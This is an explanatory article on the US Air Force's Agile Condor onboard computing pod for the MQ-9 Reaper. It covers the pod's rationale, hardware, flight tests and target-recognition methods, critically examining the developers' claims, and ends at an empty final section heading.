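# Agile Condor: the US Air Force's AI computing pod for the MQ-9 Reaper

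## Why the pod was built and what is inside it

Agile Condor is a computer housed in a pod, a streamlined equipment container that hangs under a drone's wing. It analyses the drone's sensor data during flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the US Air Force's research arm, developed it at its computing site in Rome, New York, with SRC Inc., a not-for-profit defence research company. SRC delivered the first pod in September 2016, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Air Force Research Lab Receives its First Agile Condor Pod System*. The makers meant it for several sizes of drone, including the MQ-9 Reaper, a large, armed, remotely flown surveillance aircraft built by General Atomics Aeronautical Systems. SRC (2021) later reported testing the pod on the Reaper.

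### More data than the link can carry

Most of a Reaper's work is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting and interpreting information about an area or an adversary. The aircraft collects most of this information with cameras and radar. Its daylight (electro-optical) and heat-sensing (infrared) cameras produce continuous footage, which the military calls EO/IR full-motion video. Its synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses as the aircraft moves and combines the echoes into a detailed image, by day or night and through cloud.

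The people who need this material are usually far away. A small team near the area of operations launches and lands the aircraft, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. Baghal (2016), an Air Force major, found in *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* that the Reaper sent all its surveillance data over leased commercial satellites because military ones had too little spare capacity. Under a 2010 Air Force plan that she cites, the number of daily drone patrols would have risen from 45 to 65, an increase of less than half, while the required data rate would have grown by 600 percent, largely because the sensors themselves were improving.

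Crews could also record the data on board and collect it after landing. SRC's press release on the pod, published by UAS Vision as *On-Board HPEC Processing of Big Data in a Pod*, describes the drawbacks of both recording and transmission. Recorded data becomes outdated while the aircraft flies home, and the mission ends when storage is full. Transmitting the data congests the link. Either way, analysts cannot look at all of it. Baghal repeats a count that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan gathered 24 years' worth of video in 2009 alone.

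An illustrative calculation compares the data produced by video and radar with the capacity of a satellite channel. Baghal puts an uncompressed video stream at 1.5 billion bits per second and a typical satellite channel of the time at 12.8 million. The radar figures come from *Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (Barnell, Wu and Linderman, 2012), which describes an AFRL data set with 7,500 pulses a second and each echo divided into about 32,000 steps of distance. The calculation assumes 32 bits per step. This data was for imaging city-sized areas, and the Reaper's own radar may produce less. The calculation also assumes that a computer on the aircraft has found a vehicle and sends down a target report containing a grey-scale cut-out of 128 by 128 pixels and a thousand characters of text giving place, time and type.

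| What the aircraft sends | Size | Time on a 12.8-megabit link |
|---|---|---|
| One second of uncompressed video | 1,500 megabits | about 2 minutes |
| One second of compressed video | 10 megabits | 0.8 seconds |
| One second of raw radar echoes | about 7,900 megabits | about 10 minutes |
| One target report | about 0.14 megabits | 0.01 seconds |

The second row weakens the simplest version of the argument, because compressed video fits in the channel, and an industry official whom Baghal quotes put its quality at 95 percent of the original. But one stream takes up most of the channel and leaves no room for a second. The channel was also often narrower than this. *Reaper/Predator UAV Performs In-Flight, Multiple-Spot Beam Switching On Intelsat EpicNG Satellite* (Enriquez, 2017) gives the Reaper's usual rate as 5 to 10 megabits per second. The case for an onboard computer is therefore weak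 for a single camera but strong for radar or for several sensors running at once.

Links have improved since then. Whatcott (2023), in *AATC Tests Enhanced Intelligence Gathering Capabilities with MQ-9 Reaper Upgrade*, reported that an upgrade the Air National Guard tested in 2023 more than doubles how much data an MQ-9 can send and receive. Baghal expected a new generation of commercial satellites to provide 200 megabits per second, but even at that rate, sending one second of uncompressed video would take about seven seconds. A faster link also brings analysts more footage without giving them more time to watch it.

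Edge computing means processing data where the sensor collects it instead of at a distant ground station. SRC's release calls its planned routine "detect and notify". The aircraft searches a large area with whichever sensor suits the job, the onboard computer spots something of interest, and a camera takes a closer look before the system alerts the operators. SRC presented this as a future capability, and its promise of alerts within minutes was a sales claim about the design, unsupported by measurements.

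AFRL also wanted the drone to keep working when its link was down, a problem that more bandwidth could not solve. This purpose was less prominent in SRC's publicity. In *Agile Condor*, a set of AFRL conference slides, Barnell and Raymond (2015) sketch a mission in which the drone loses its satellite navigation and its communications. Software on the pod takes over navigation and target recognition, the aircraft steers around a threat, and the mission continues. The slides list benefits both with a human "in the loop", where onboard processing cuts the traffic on the link, and with the human "out of the loop", where the drone carries on with surveillance and tries to survive. Jamming was a real concern. Baghal cites 50 documented cases of interference with satellite links that the US military was using, over 16 months of the Iraq war.

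### The Condor cluster

AFRL already knew how much computing the radar half of the problem took, because it had built a supercomputer partly for that purpose. A single radar pulse gives the distance to a reflecting object but little information about where the object lies along the arc at that distance. Combining pulses from many points on the flight path locates it. Backprojection, the method that gives the best images, builds the scene pixel by pixel. For each pulse, it calculates the distance from the antenna to the pixel, looks up the echo from that distance, and adds it to the pixel's total. The contributions reinforce one another where there is a real object and largely cancel elsewhere.

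The cost is easy to estimate, since every pixel needs a calculation for every pulse. Barnell and colleagues counted 96 arithmetic operations per pixel per pulse and got this down to 71 by replacing an expensive square root with an approximation. Their pixels were about 25 centimetres across. A square 5 kilometres on a side then holds 400 million of them, and using all 7,500 pulses every second requires

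400,000,000 × 7,500 × 71 ≈ 213 trillion operations per second.

Engineers measure such speeds in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point calculations per second. Barnell and colleagues give a figure of "hundreds of teraflops" for images with billions of pixels, so the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

AFRL's Information Directorate built Condor, a 500-teraflops cluster, in Rome after winning a two-million-dollar project in 2010. The cluster combined 1,716 PlayStation 3 games consoles with Intel servers and graphics processors. For forming radar images, a PlayStation cost about a fifth as much per unit of speed as an Intel server and used about a third of the power. But the whole cluster drew 256 kilowatts at full load, more than any drone can supply.

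Mark Barnell and colleagues gave the laboratory's long-term goal as the fastest possible embedded computing within the limits of size, weight and power (SWaP) that an aircraft imposes on everything it carries. The cluster and the pod share a laboratory, a research aim and at least one researcher, Barnell, who was first author of the cluster paper and of the slides about the pod three years later. The pod's name may also come from the cluster, but Barnell and Raymond did not explain it.

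### The hardware, from the outside in

The pod's outer shell is a tube 12 inches (30 centimetres) in diameter. In the design paper, *Agile Condor* (2015), AFRL specified a pod that was already certified for flight and that engineers could lengthen to hold more equipment. Reusing a proven shape avoids much of the aerodynamic and structural work a new one would need. The pod can take data from sensors elsewhere on the aircraft, or it can carry a radar antenna inside, with a nose and tail made of material that lets radio waves through. An AFRL fact sheet cited by AFCEA set limits of 60 pounds (27 kilograms) for weight and less than 500 watts for power. The pod uses only the power and ports already available under the wing, according to SRC's *High Performance Embedded Computing*.

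The 12-inch tube is the figure to trust, although other dimensions have been published. *JAIC Smart Sensor plays key role in USAF advanced ISR pod prototype*, Munoz's article for the defence publisher Janes, describes Agile Condor as a series of "30-square-inch compartments" between 28 and 60 inches long. Those dimensions almost certainly belong to AgilePod, another AFRL pod, which the contractor KEYW built to carry interchangeable sensors. Alia-Novobilski's *AgilePod ‘reconfiguring’ ISR mission* gives that pod's compartments as 30 inches square and 28 to 60 inches long. The lengths match exactly, but "30 inches square" has become "30 square inches", an area not much bigger than a postcard. The confusion is understandable because AFRL was also preparing AgilePod for flights on the MQ-9.

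The pod is cooled by outside air, which enters through a filtered inlet without being chilled or pressurised first and leaves through an exhaust. The air does not need to touch the electronics, which sit in a sealed metal chassis. Heat conducts from the chips through metal to fins on the outside of the chassis, where the air carries it away.

The chassis has 14 slots for 3U VPX circuit boards. VPX is a family of standards for rugged computers that specifies the size of the boards, their connectors, and the backplane, the panel of sockets through which the boards exchange data. 3U is the smaller of the two usual board sizes, at 160 square centimetres against 373 for the larger. Cooper and Littlefield recount in *OpenVPX* that the industry adopted VPX in 2007 because the older VME standard could not keep up with faster signals. The first version left suppliers so much freedom that boards from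 different companies often failed to work together. A follow-up standard, OpenVPX, narrowed the choices to a set of agreed layouts. Barnell and Raymond list OpenVPX among their "design considerations" but do not say that the pod complied with it.

Three processing slices do the computing. In each, a switch card connects two pairs of processors. Each pair consists of a single-board computer with an Intel i7 chip and a graphics processing unit (GPU). A GPU performs the same simple calculation on many pieces of data at once, which suits both radar imaging and the neural networks that recognise objects. The GPUs were mobile versions of Nvidia's Kepler, the kind used in laptops, where heat and battery life impose similar limits.

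Barnell and Raymond also list several fast data connections and an 800-watt power supply, which is well above the intended consumption and presumably leaves room for expansion. One of the connections accepts 16 billion bits per second, more than a thousand times the capacity of the satellite channel in the example above. The main idea of the pod is that a sensor can feed the computer at full speed and only the results have to go over the satellite link. The pod also had an option for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, to do a first round of filtering on the heaviest incoming signals. The chassis also accepts solid-state drives, so the aircraft can still carry its raw data back.

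### Speed and power

Barnell and Raymond rate each pair of processors at 1,096 billion operations per second. With two pairs in each of three slices, the pod's peak speed is

3 × 2 × 1,096 billion ≈ 6.6 trillion operations per second,

or 6.6 teraflops if these are all floating-point operations. SRC's web page rounds the figure to "seven teraflops". The press release of 2016 has a higher one, more than 7.5 teraflops at better than 15 gigaflops (billions of calculations per second) per watt, which works out at roughly 500 watts. SRC did not break that number down. It may reflect newer boards than those in the 2015 slides, or include the arithmetic that the Intel chips can do on their own. Either way, both figures fall inside AFRL's 2015 goal of 5 to 10 teraflops for 400 to 500 watts.

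| Machine | Peak speed (teraflops) | Power | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor cluster | 500 | 256 kilowatts | 2 |
| Computer that AFRL flew in July 2015 | 18 | 1,400 watts | 13 |
| Agile Condor, 2015 goal | 5–10 | 400–500 watts | 10–25 |
| Agile Condor, from the 2015 parts list | 6.6 | 400–500 watts (goal) | 13–16 |
| Agile Condor, SRC's 2016 release | over 7.5 | about 500 watts (implied) | over 15 |

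The pod did several times more computation per watt than the cluster, but hardly more than the computer AFRL had flown in 2015. Its advance was that it was small enough, and used little enough power, to fly on an ordinary drone. Its total computing power was modest. By the radar arithmetic above, 6.6 teraflops would refresh the image of a square about 900 metres on a side once a second, and the full 5-kilometre scene would need about thirty times as much.

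Even that assumes peak speed, with every arithmetic unit constantly busy, and real programs fall well short. When Barnell and colleagues timed a PlayStation on radar imaging, it reached 0.32 gigaflops per watt, about a sixth of the cluster's headline figure. The comparison is rough because the headline figure also covers the cluster's GPUs. SRC's and AFRL's numbers for the pod are all peak ratings or goals, not measured speeds on a working task.

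### Commercial parts and what they cost

Nearly everything in the chassis is a commercial product or a rugged version of one. In a release carried by UAS Vision, SRC said this allowed quick upgrades, lower costs over the system's life and less time out of service. The open standard serves the same end by setting rules for each board's size, pins and signals, so a customer can replace a board with a faster one, perhaps from a competitor of the original supplier, and keep the rest of the machine. AFRL was counting on this because it planned to add neuromorphic chips, processors loosely modelled on networks of neurons, once they were ready. SRC still sells the architecture on this basis. Its *Agile Condor® High-Performance Embedded Computing* advertises alignment with SOSA, a newer standard for military sensor systems, and use of the computer in vehicles and at fixed sites as well as in pods.

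A fixed standard can also keep out the newest technology, as Cooper and Littlefield, who both worked for companies that make such boards, acknowledged. The pod's parts list is an example of this lag. The Kepler GPUs in AFRL's slides were already a generation old in 2015, since Nvidia had introduced Kepler in 2012 and its successor in 2014.

The other drawback of laptop chips is that they need protection. They are designed for use on a desk with a fan, but a Reaper's pod has to cope with vibration, runway dust and severe cold at altitude. The sealed chassis keeps out dirt and moisture, but it also rules out blowing air directly over the chips, so all the heat has to pass through metal, which adds weight. Nearly all of the 500 watts ends up as heat. SRC advertises the pod for flight at 26,000 feet, where the air is very cold but carries heat away poorly because it is less than half as dense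 as at sea level. The chassis maker Atrenne describes the same conflict between cooling and weight in *Unique Chassis Designs for UAV Programs*, which says that cooling a sealed 3U VPX computer at 10,000 feet was not difficult and that the challenge was to make it light. Barnell and Raymond gave no temperature or vibration limits for Agile Condor, so outsiders cannot judge how much margin the design has.

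Shephard Media's *USAF lab gets first Agile Condor pod* (2016) reported that SRC announced the delivery of the first pod on 19 September 2016. The delivery was part of a three-year contract, with flight tests due that autumn. AFCEA added that SRC expected to deliver a second system "with embedded computing" by the end of 2017, which leaves some doubt about whether the 2016 pod had all its processors on board.

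## Flight tests from 2015 to 2021

AFRL and its contractors have publicly described flights in 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2020. SRC published another account in February 2021, which could describe the 2020 flight or a later one. All these accounts come from organisations that built the system or paid for it.

| Date | Aircraft | Equipment | Task | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Not named | Forerunner computer | Forming radar images | AFRL |
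| June–August 2017 and May 2018 | Not named | Agile Condor computer | Machine learning on images, video and radar | AFRL |
| 2020 (announced 3 September) | MQ-9 | Agile Condor pod | Detecting, identifying and tracking targets | General Atomics |
| Unclear (announced 25 February 2021) | MQ-9 | Agile Condor pod | Detecting, tracking and classifying urban convoys | SRC |

### Radar imaging over Utah, July 2015

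In July 2015, AFRL flew a forerunner of Agile Condor in Utah. The computer was rated at 18 teraflops and 1,400 watts and ran AirWASP, the laboratory's processing software. Two months later, Barnell and Raymond showed a range-Doppler plot and a radar image from these flights. The plot sorts radar echoes by distance and by how fast the reflecting object is approaching or receding. Its label, "Flight 1, Orbit 4", suggests that the aircraft circled the scene and flew more than once. The radar image was marked as preliminary and had pixels half a metre apart.

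With pixels half a metre apart, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 32 pixels, enough to show that something is there but not much of its shape. The radar may have captured even less detail, because software can place pixels closer together than the radar can distinguish objects. Half-metre pixels also take little computation. If the radar sent 7,500 pulses a second, like the one in AFRL's earlier data set, a computer running at a peak speed of 18 teraflops could refresh the image of a square nearly 3 kilometres on a side every second.

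So AFRL was testing whether a fast computer could form radar images aboard an aircraft. The Agile Condor pod did not exist yet, and the Utah machine used nearly three times the power that the pod would have. Barnell and Raymond did not report any target recognition. Their slides describe the "processing pod" as "flight tested", but they also list the pod with its computer as future work, so the label presumably refers to the certified shell that AFRL was reusing.

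### The flight planned for October 2016

AFRL intended to fly the finished pod in October 2016, but there is no public evidence that it did. The schedule was tight, since SRC had announced the pod's delivery only on 19 September. Aviation Today and The War Zone, a defence news site, both mentioned the plan in 2020, but neither reported that the flight took place.

AFRL first ran machine learning (software that learns to recognise patterns from examples) on Agile Condor during a flight in June 2017. If the pod flew in 2016, that flight must have been simpler, perhaps to check its fit and cooling or to repeat the radar imaging.

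### Machine learning in the air, 2017 and 2018

*High-Performance Computing (HPC) and Machine Learning Demonstrated in Flight Using Agile Condor®*, a 2018 conference paper by Stokes, Raymond and colleagues, is the record of those first machine-learning flights. It covers flights from June to August 2017 and in May 2018. Barnell and Raymond were two of its six authors, so it is the developers' own account.

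The computer ran two machine-learning methods at the same time on the same data from several sensors, including optical cameras, full-motion video and radar. Because the data was identical, a better score could not be due to better light, a better viewing angle or easier targets, as it might have been if each method had flown on a different day. Running the methods together also let the researchers compare them during the flight, for instance by weighing accuracy against speed. In their abstract, Stokes and colleagues did not name the two methods or say which did better. They listed several kinds of neural network that the system can run, but did not say which, if any, it ran in flight.

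It is also uncertain whether the flight tests used any of the neuromorphic chips that AFRL planned to add. An earlier version of the abstract, in the programme IEEE HPEC's *2018 IEEE High Performance Extreme Computing Conference* (2018), describes a future aim of exploiting data "on a neuromorphic compute platform". The published abstract has only "on a platform". Both versions describe the research's future direction, so neither is evidence that such a chip had flown. Aviation Today later wrote, citing SRC, that the pod uses neuromorphic computers, but did not link this to a particular flight.

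Stokes and colleagues report that the Air Force flew the system in both 2017 and 2018, before it hired General Atomics to put it on the Reaper. The War Zone wrote in 2020 that it was unclear whether the Air Force had done so. How the system was flown remains unclear, because the abstract describes flights of the Agile Condor "architecture" without identifying the aircraft or specifying that the computer was in its pod.

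Little information is available about what the software found, and it is second-hand. *Machine Learning at the Network Edge* (2019), an academic survey, mentions a successful demonstration in 2018 in which Agile Condor identified a real convoy. The May flights took place in the same year, but the survey does not link the demonstration to them. CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, advertised a webinar about a demonstration in which the software detected and classified "several ground-based objects and signals". The notice is undated, so it could refer to these flights or to later ones.

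CSIAC also called Agile Condor a "flexible airborne testbed", which is probably the best description of it in these years. AFRL used the flights to collect data and try out combinations of hardware and software. In that sense, a flight could succeed if the equipment worked and the researchers learned something, even if the software was not good enough for a crew to rely on.

### The Reaper flight, 2019–2020

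General Atomics' *GA-ASI To Demonstrate Agile Condor Capability for USAF* (2019), a press release of 16 September, announced an Air Force contract to demonstrate the system on a company-owned MQ-9. The company planned to integrate Agile Condor with the aircraft over ten months, starting that September. It did not disclose the contract's value.

David Alexander, the company's president, said that the Reaper would watch a large area, identify "pre-defined targets of interest" by itself and transmit their locations. "Pre-defined" means that people choose in advance what kinds of object the software looks for, which is a narrower task than noticing anything suspicious. General Atomics also described the flights as an experiment to find the best AI methods for finding, identifying and tracking those targets. It expected large savings on the satellite link because, in a fully autonomous mode, the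 aircraft could leave the link unused until it had a target to report, and then send only the image and the location.

On 3 September 2020, General Atomics announced in *GA-ASI Successfully Demonstrates High-Powered Computing at the Edge* (2020) that it had flown the pod on an MQ-9 at its test and training centre in Grand Forks, North Dakota, with SRC's support. The company did not date the flight, as The War Zone noted. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, called it the first test flight and said it had happened "recently". If the integration took the planned ten months from September 2019, the flight most likely took place in July or August 2020.

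The pod worked with two of the Reaper's sensors, the EO/IR camera and General Atomics' Lynx radar. General Atomics said the software could detect, correlate, identify and track targets. The company did not explain "correlate", which probably means recognising that a radar echo and a shape in the video are the same object.

Alexander called the result "proof positive" that the company could "accurately and effectively" shorten the observe, orient, decide and act cycle, the military's term for the steps between seeing something and responding to it. The release contains no measurements to support this. To support the claim, General Atomics would need to time how long operators took to learn of a target with and without the pod, and count how often the software was right. The company also did not report which AI method had worked best, although finding that out was a stated purpose of the flights.

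The flight showed that the pod could fly on a Reaper and take data from its sensors. The larger claims deserve more caution, partly because General Atomics had a commercial interest in them. Earlier in 2020 the Air Force had proposed to stop buying the MQ-9, as FlightGlobal reported, and the company was trying to show that the aircraft could take on new missions.

Munoz (2020) quoted Nand Mulchandani, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), as saying that the centre was a partner in both the algorithms and the testing, particularly for detecting objects in video. Munoz linked this partnership to the North Dakota flight. Some of the software on board may therefore have come from the JAIC, but as a partner, the centre was not an independent judge of the project.

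### SRC's account of February 2021

On 10 September 2020, a week after the Grand Forks announcement, Colonel Brad Boyd, the JAIC's chief of joint warfighting operations, told reporters that Agile Condor would undergo classified testing over the next year, according to Aviation Today. No unclassified demonstrations were scheduled.

On 25 February 2021, SRC published an account of a test on the Reaper. The company said the system had used gigabytes of radar and video data to detect, track and classify convoys in an urban setting. People often date the Reaper test to 2021, probably because of this announcement, but no public source establishes whether SRC was describing the 2020 flight or a new one.

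The 2020 flight seems more likely. The aircraft and the types of sensor match, and Boyd's statement makes a new unclassified demonstration in the intervening months unlikely. Companies often publicise tests long after they happen. However, Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the Pentagon was planning more tests of the pod on the MQ-9. One could have taken place by February, and the Air Force could have cleared a few sentences about it for release.

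SRC's account is more specific than General Atomics' because it describes a task, following a convoy through a city. This is harder than following one across open desert because buildings block the view, and ordinary traffic can look much like a convoy when cars queue at a junction. SRC did not give details needed to judge how impressive the result is, such as how busy the streets were and whether the software had trained on similar scenes.

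"Gigabytes of data" could come from a few seconds of a flight or from several hours. At the data rates worked out earlier for the satellite link, one gigabyte is about one second of raw radar echoes, five seconds of uncompressed video or 13 minutes of compressed video.

AFRL continued to fund development, awarding SRC $14.5 million in October 2021 for "Multi-Domain Agile Condor Enhancements", according to contract notices collected by HigherGov, a procurement database. In March 2024 AFRL added $12.4 million for work that included a "real-time flight demonstration", due to be completed by 8 October 2026. SRC (2024) described the system as "ground and flight-demonstrated" but did not say which flights it meant. The new contract is evidence that AFRL found the project worth continuing, but it does not show how well the earlier flights went.

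### The missing measurements

Neither General Atomics nor SRC published a detection rate (the share of real targets that the software finds) or a false-alarm rate (how often it reports something that is not a target) for the Reaper. Each figure means little without the other, because software can find every target by reporting every vehicle it sees, or raise few false alarms by reporting almost nothing.

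Even a small error rate can make most reports false when targets are rare. Suppose a Reaper surveys a district with 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are targets. The software finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. These rates are invented but would be respectable for a system like this. The crew receives 9 correct reports and about 100 false ones, so more than nine in ten are wrong.

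The reports would use little of the satellite link's capacity. At 0.14 megabits each, all 109 come to about 15 megabits, which would take a little over a second to send on the 12.8-megabit channel used in the earlier comparison. With a false-alarm rate ten times higher, sending the reports would still take only about 11 seconds. A poor detector can therefore save almost as much bandwidth as a good one, but at that higher rate people would have to check a thousand false reports.

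Missed targets are harder to notice than false alarms. The War Zone explained that Agile Condor would discard imagery in which it found nothing useful instead of sending it to analysts. If the software overlooked a vehicle, nobody on the ground would have an image showing the mistake unless the aircraft also stored the raw data and brought it back. Testers can measure how often this happens by placing known vehicles on the ground and counting how many the software reports. The companies did not say whether they had done this at Grand Forks.

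They also did not publish the number of sorties, the altitude, the weather or the kinds of target. "Successfully" in a press release could describe one good flight in clear weather or twenty flights in varied conditions, which would support very different conclusions. General Atomics did not report a measured reduction in data either. It said that onboard processing reduces the bandwidth needed to share target information, but this follows from the design and would be true of almost any such system.

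General Atomics also did not report cutting the data link during the Grand Forks flight, and it mentioned operating in "contested or denied environments" only as a goal. Boyd said the pod would let an MQ-9 that had lost contact with its ground station keep watching its targets until the connection returned, instead of flying back to base. AFRL had wanted this capability since at least 2015.

Secrecy may explain much of the gap in information after September 2020. The Air Force has good reason to hide how well a surveillance system works, because an adversary who knows what it misses can exploit that. But Boyd was speaking about future tests, a week after the Grand Forks flight was announced. General Atomics had chosen to publicise that flight, and it released its conclusions without the supporting numbers.

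## How the onboard computer finds and classifies targets

AFRL and SRC have not published the target-recognition software that flew on the Reaper, but they have described some related laboratory work, and the general method is well known. Most systems first search the whole image quickly for places that might contain a target, then reject those that are only natural clutter, and finally classify the remaining objects. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this sequence to a 1993 Lincoln Laboratory design.

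### From radar echo to report

The truck first has to appear in an image. SRC's software for making images from radar data is AirWASP, short for Airborne Wide Area SAR Processing, which AFRL ran on the forerunner computer over Utah in 2015. SRC describes it as "distributed" in text reprinted by UAS Vision, presumably meaning that it divides the work among several processors. The pod may not have used AirWASP on the Reaper, since SRC lists linking AirWASP with Agile Condor as a future capability. The aircraft's own radar could have supplied finished images instead. Video does not need this step because each frame is already an image.

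In the radar image, the truck is a cluster of bright pixels, because metal sides and corners reflect strongly. The field around it is grainy. Each pixel combines echoes from many small reflectors, which happen to reinforce one another in some places and cancel in others. A single brightness limit for the whole scene would therefore work badly. The classic detector, known as a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, compares each pixel with the average brightness of the ground nearby. In the simplest statistical model of this graininess, the chance that a pixel of empty ground is more than T times as bright as its surroundings is e^(−T). To limit false alarms to one pixel in a million, the detector needs

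T = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8.

The 5-kilometre square from the earlier radar imaging estimate has 400 million pixels, so about 400 of them would still pass by chance. Requiring several adjacent bright pixels removes most of these, but not sheds, fences and rocks that really are bright.

In the laboratory, AFRL and SRC used a similar "filter and threshold" step to pick out parts of radar images for classification. Barnell and Cicotta (2019) mention the step in *Low Power Computing and Simultaneous Multi-Int processing using IBM’s NS16e* but do not describe it further.

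The software then cuts out a small square around the truck, called an image chip, and passes it to a neural network. For images this is usually a convolutional network, which slides small grids of numbers, often three by three, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the grid's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. One grid might give a high total on a vertical edge and another on an isolated bright point. Later layers repeat the process on these totals and so respond to larger patterns, such as a row of bright points along a truck's side. During training, a program adjusts the numbers in the grids until the network's outputs match the labels on thousands of example images.

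The last layer produces a score for each type of vehicle. *Neural Network Approaches for Enabling Automatic Target Recognition* (Vineyard, Kagie and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, shows how a network usually turns these scores into percentages. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become about 66, 24 and 10 percent. The percentages always add up to 100, so if the truck's type was missing from the training data, the network still splits the full 100 percent among the types it has.

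A region-proposal network can replace the detector. At each position in the image, it tries boxes of several shapes, scores how likely each is to contain an object of any kind, and adjusts the edges of the best ones. Another network then classifies what is inside them. The developers' paper on the 2017 and 2018 flights lists region-proposal networks among its keywords but does not mention them in its abstract. The abstract does mention recurrent networks, but says only that they "can be utilized". These networks process a sequence in order and carry forward a numerical summary of what came before. In video, this can help to identify a truck that is half hidden by a tree in the current frame.

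If the truck drives off, the software has to link successive detections of it into a track. A standard tracker predicts the truck's next position from its last position and speed, then picks the nearest detection. At 54 kilometres an hour, the truck moves half a metre between video frames, so the match is easy. If ten seconds pass between radar images, it moves 150 metres, perhaps past several similar vehicles. Radar processing also assumes a still scene, so a moving truck can appear smeared or in the wrong place. SRC has not explained how its software tracked the convoys described in its 2021 account.

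To match the truck across sensors, the computer must convert its position in each image to map coordinates. If the combined error is 10 metres and cars are queuing 6 metres apart, a radar echo could match any of several vehicles in the video. Comparing size and speed would narrow the choice. The developers have not published their matching method either.

Finally, the pod sends the operator a short report with a picture and a location. General Atomics calls this "nomination", according to Aviation Today (2020). The software proposes the truck as a target, and the decision whether to attack is separate.

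### Two laboratory experiments

The same AFRL–SRC group published two laboratory experiments on the classification step. Both used neuromorphic chips, which AFRL hoped to add to the pod, so neither measured the pod in flight or the processors it was built with.

The radar images in one of them came from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), the field's standard test set. AFRL, Sandia and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA collected it in the late 1990s. Researchers mostly use its one-foot-resolution images of ten vehicle types, including a T-72 tank, a military truck and a bulldozer. In the usual test, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down) of 17 degrees and then classifies images taken at 15 degrees.

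AFRL ran the experiment on BlueRaven, a computer it built with IBM and unveiled in 2018. BlueRaven has 64 of IBM's TrueNorth chips on four boards. Each chip has a million artificial neurons, each of which sends a pulse only when its combined input crosses a threshold, so inactive parts of the chip use little power. In an earlier AFRL test, TrueNorth identified vehicles in radar images about as accurately as a conventional computer while using less than a twentieth of the energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Air Force Tests IBM’s Brain-Inspired Chip as an Aerial Tank Spotter* (2017). Aviation Today (2018) reported that AFRL expected to demonstrate an airborne application developed on BlueRaven by 2019, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

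Barnell and Cicotta used half of a 16-chip board to classify radar images from the MSTAR dataset and the other half to classify overhead photographs from the US Geological Survey. The board classified 16,000 small images per second, half from each set. It was 99 percent accurate on the photographs, but AFRL withheld its accuracy on the radar images.

It is unclear which task the 99 percent figure measures. The BlueRaven slides describe the optical network as sorting images into 26 classes and the radar network as making a two-way choice. These descriptions look swapped, because the photographs showed scenes "with and without vehicles". If so, the figure measures how well the optical network decides whether a vehicle is present, which is much easier than naming its type.

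BlueRaven's efficiency figure also needs checking. The slides give 1,066 classifications per second per watt alongside a power consumption of 5.5 watts for the TrueNorth chips. But

16,000 ÷ 1,066 ≈ 15 watts,

whereas 5.5 watts would give about 2,900 classifications per second per watt. The published paper by Barnell and colleagues, *Demonstrating Advanced Machine Learning and Neuromorphic Computing Using IBM’s NS16e* (2020), explains the difference. The whole board never drew more than 15 watts, and the 1,066 refers to the board. That is the fairer figure to quote, although it still leaves out the server that fed the board, which had two ten-core Intel processors and probably did the filtering.

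The board would use 15 watts, about 3 percent of the pod's power budget. It classified a photograph of 5,000 by 5,000 pixels in three seconds. At 8,000 image chips per second, that is about 24,000 chips, each roughly 32 by 32 pixels if laid edge to edge. A processor that handled only ten chips per second would need 40 minutes for the same number, so it could be useful on an aircraft only if a detector first reduced the scene to a few dozen candidates.

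The other experiment, in *Target Classification in Synthetic Aperture Radar and Optical Imagery* (Barnell, Raymond and colleagues, 2020), used Intel's neuromorphic research chip Loihi to classify targets in both kinds of image. A fact sheet from AFRL (2023) describes plans to use Intel's newer Loihi 2 in air and space experiments, and DefenseScoop's *What IBM’s new AI-enabling, brain-inspired computer chips could mean for DOD* (2023) reported that AFRL was also working on uses for NorthPole, a later IBM chip.

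### False alarms and discarded images

An accuracy of 99 percent can still produce many false alarms on a whole photograph. If 20 of the 24,000 image chips contain a target, an error rate of 1 percent on the rest means about 240 false alarms. A program that never reported anything would be correct on about 99.9 percent of the chips but useless. Laboratory test sets hide this problem because they usually contain similar numbers of each class.

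Raising the detection threshold, the score at which the software reports an object, reduces the false alarms but misses more targets. As an illustration, suppose that scores for empty ground average 0 and scores for targets average 4, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The same photograph then gives these results on average:

| Threshold | Targets found (of 20) | Targets missed | False alarms |
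|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 546 |
| 3 | 17 | 3 | 32 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

No threshold gives both few misses and few false alarms. Getting both requires scores that separate targets from empty ground more clearly, which means a better image, a better network or a second look. SRC's "detect and notify" routine takes a second look by using a camera to check what another sensor has found. If each check takes five seconds, the camera needs 47 minutes to check the detections at the lowest threshold in the table and four minutes at the middle one.

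Repeated looks with the same sensor reduce false alarms less than they would if the errors were independent. In that case, requiring two detections in a row would cut a 1 percent error rate to 0.01 percent. Errors from random graininess are roughly independent, but a shed that resembles a truck will probably still resemble one in the next image.

When the pod deletes images that it wrongly classifies as empty, analysts lose a record they might need. If they learn a week later that a farmhouse mattered, they cannot check which vehicles stopped there. Developers also lose training examples, and if they retrain the software only on the images it sent, it will tend to keep missing the same things.

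Storing all the data would avoid this, but is practical only for some sensors. At the data rates used earlier for the satellite link, an hour of compressed video takes up 4.5 gigabytes, which is easy to store, but an hour of raw radar echoes takes up about 3.6 terabytes. The pod could also send down a random sample of the images it had judged empty. But with the middle threshold, a sample of one image chip in a thousand would include one of the three missed targets only about once in 330 photographs. It would be better to check images that scored just below the threshold.

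### New terrain, new angles and unfamiliar vehicles

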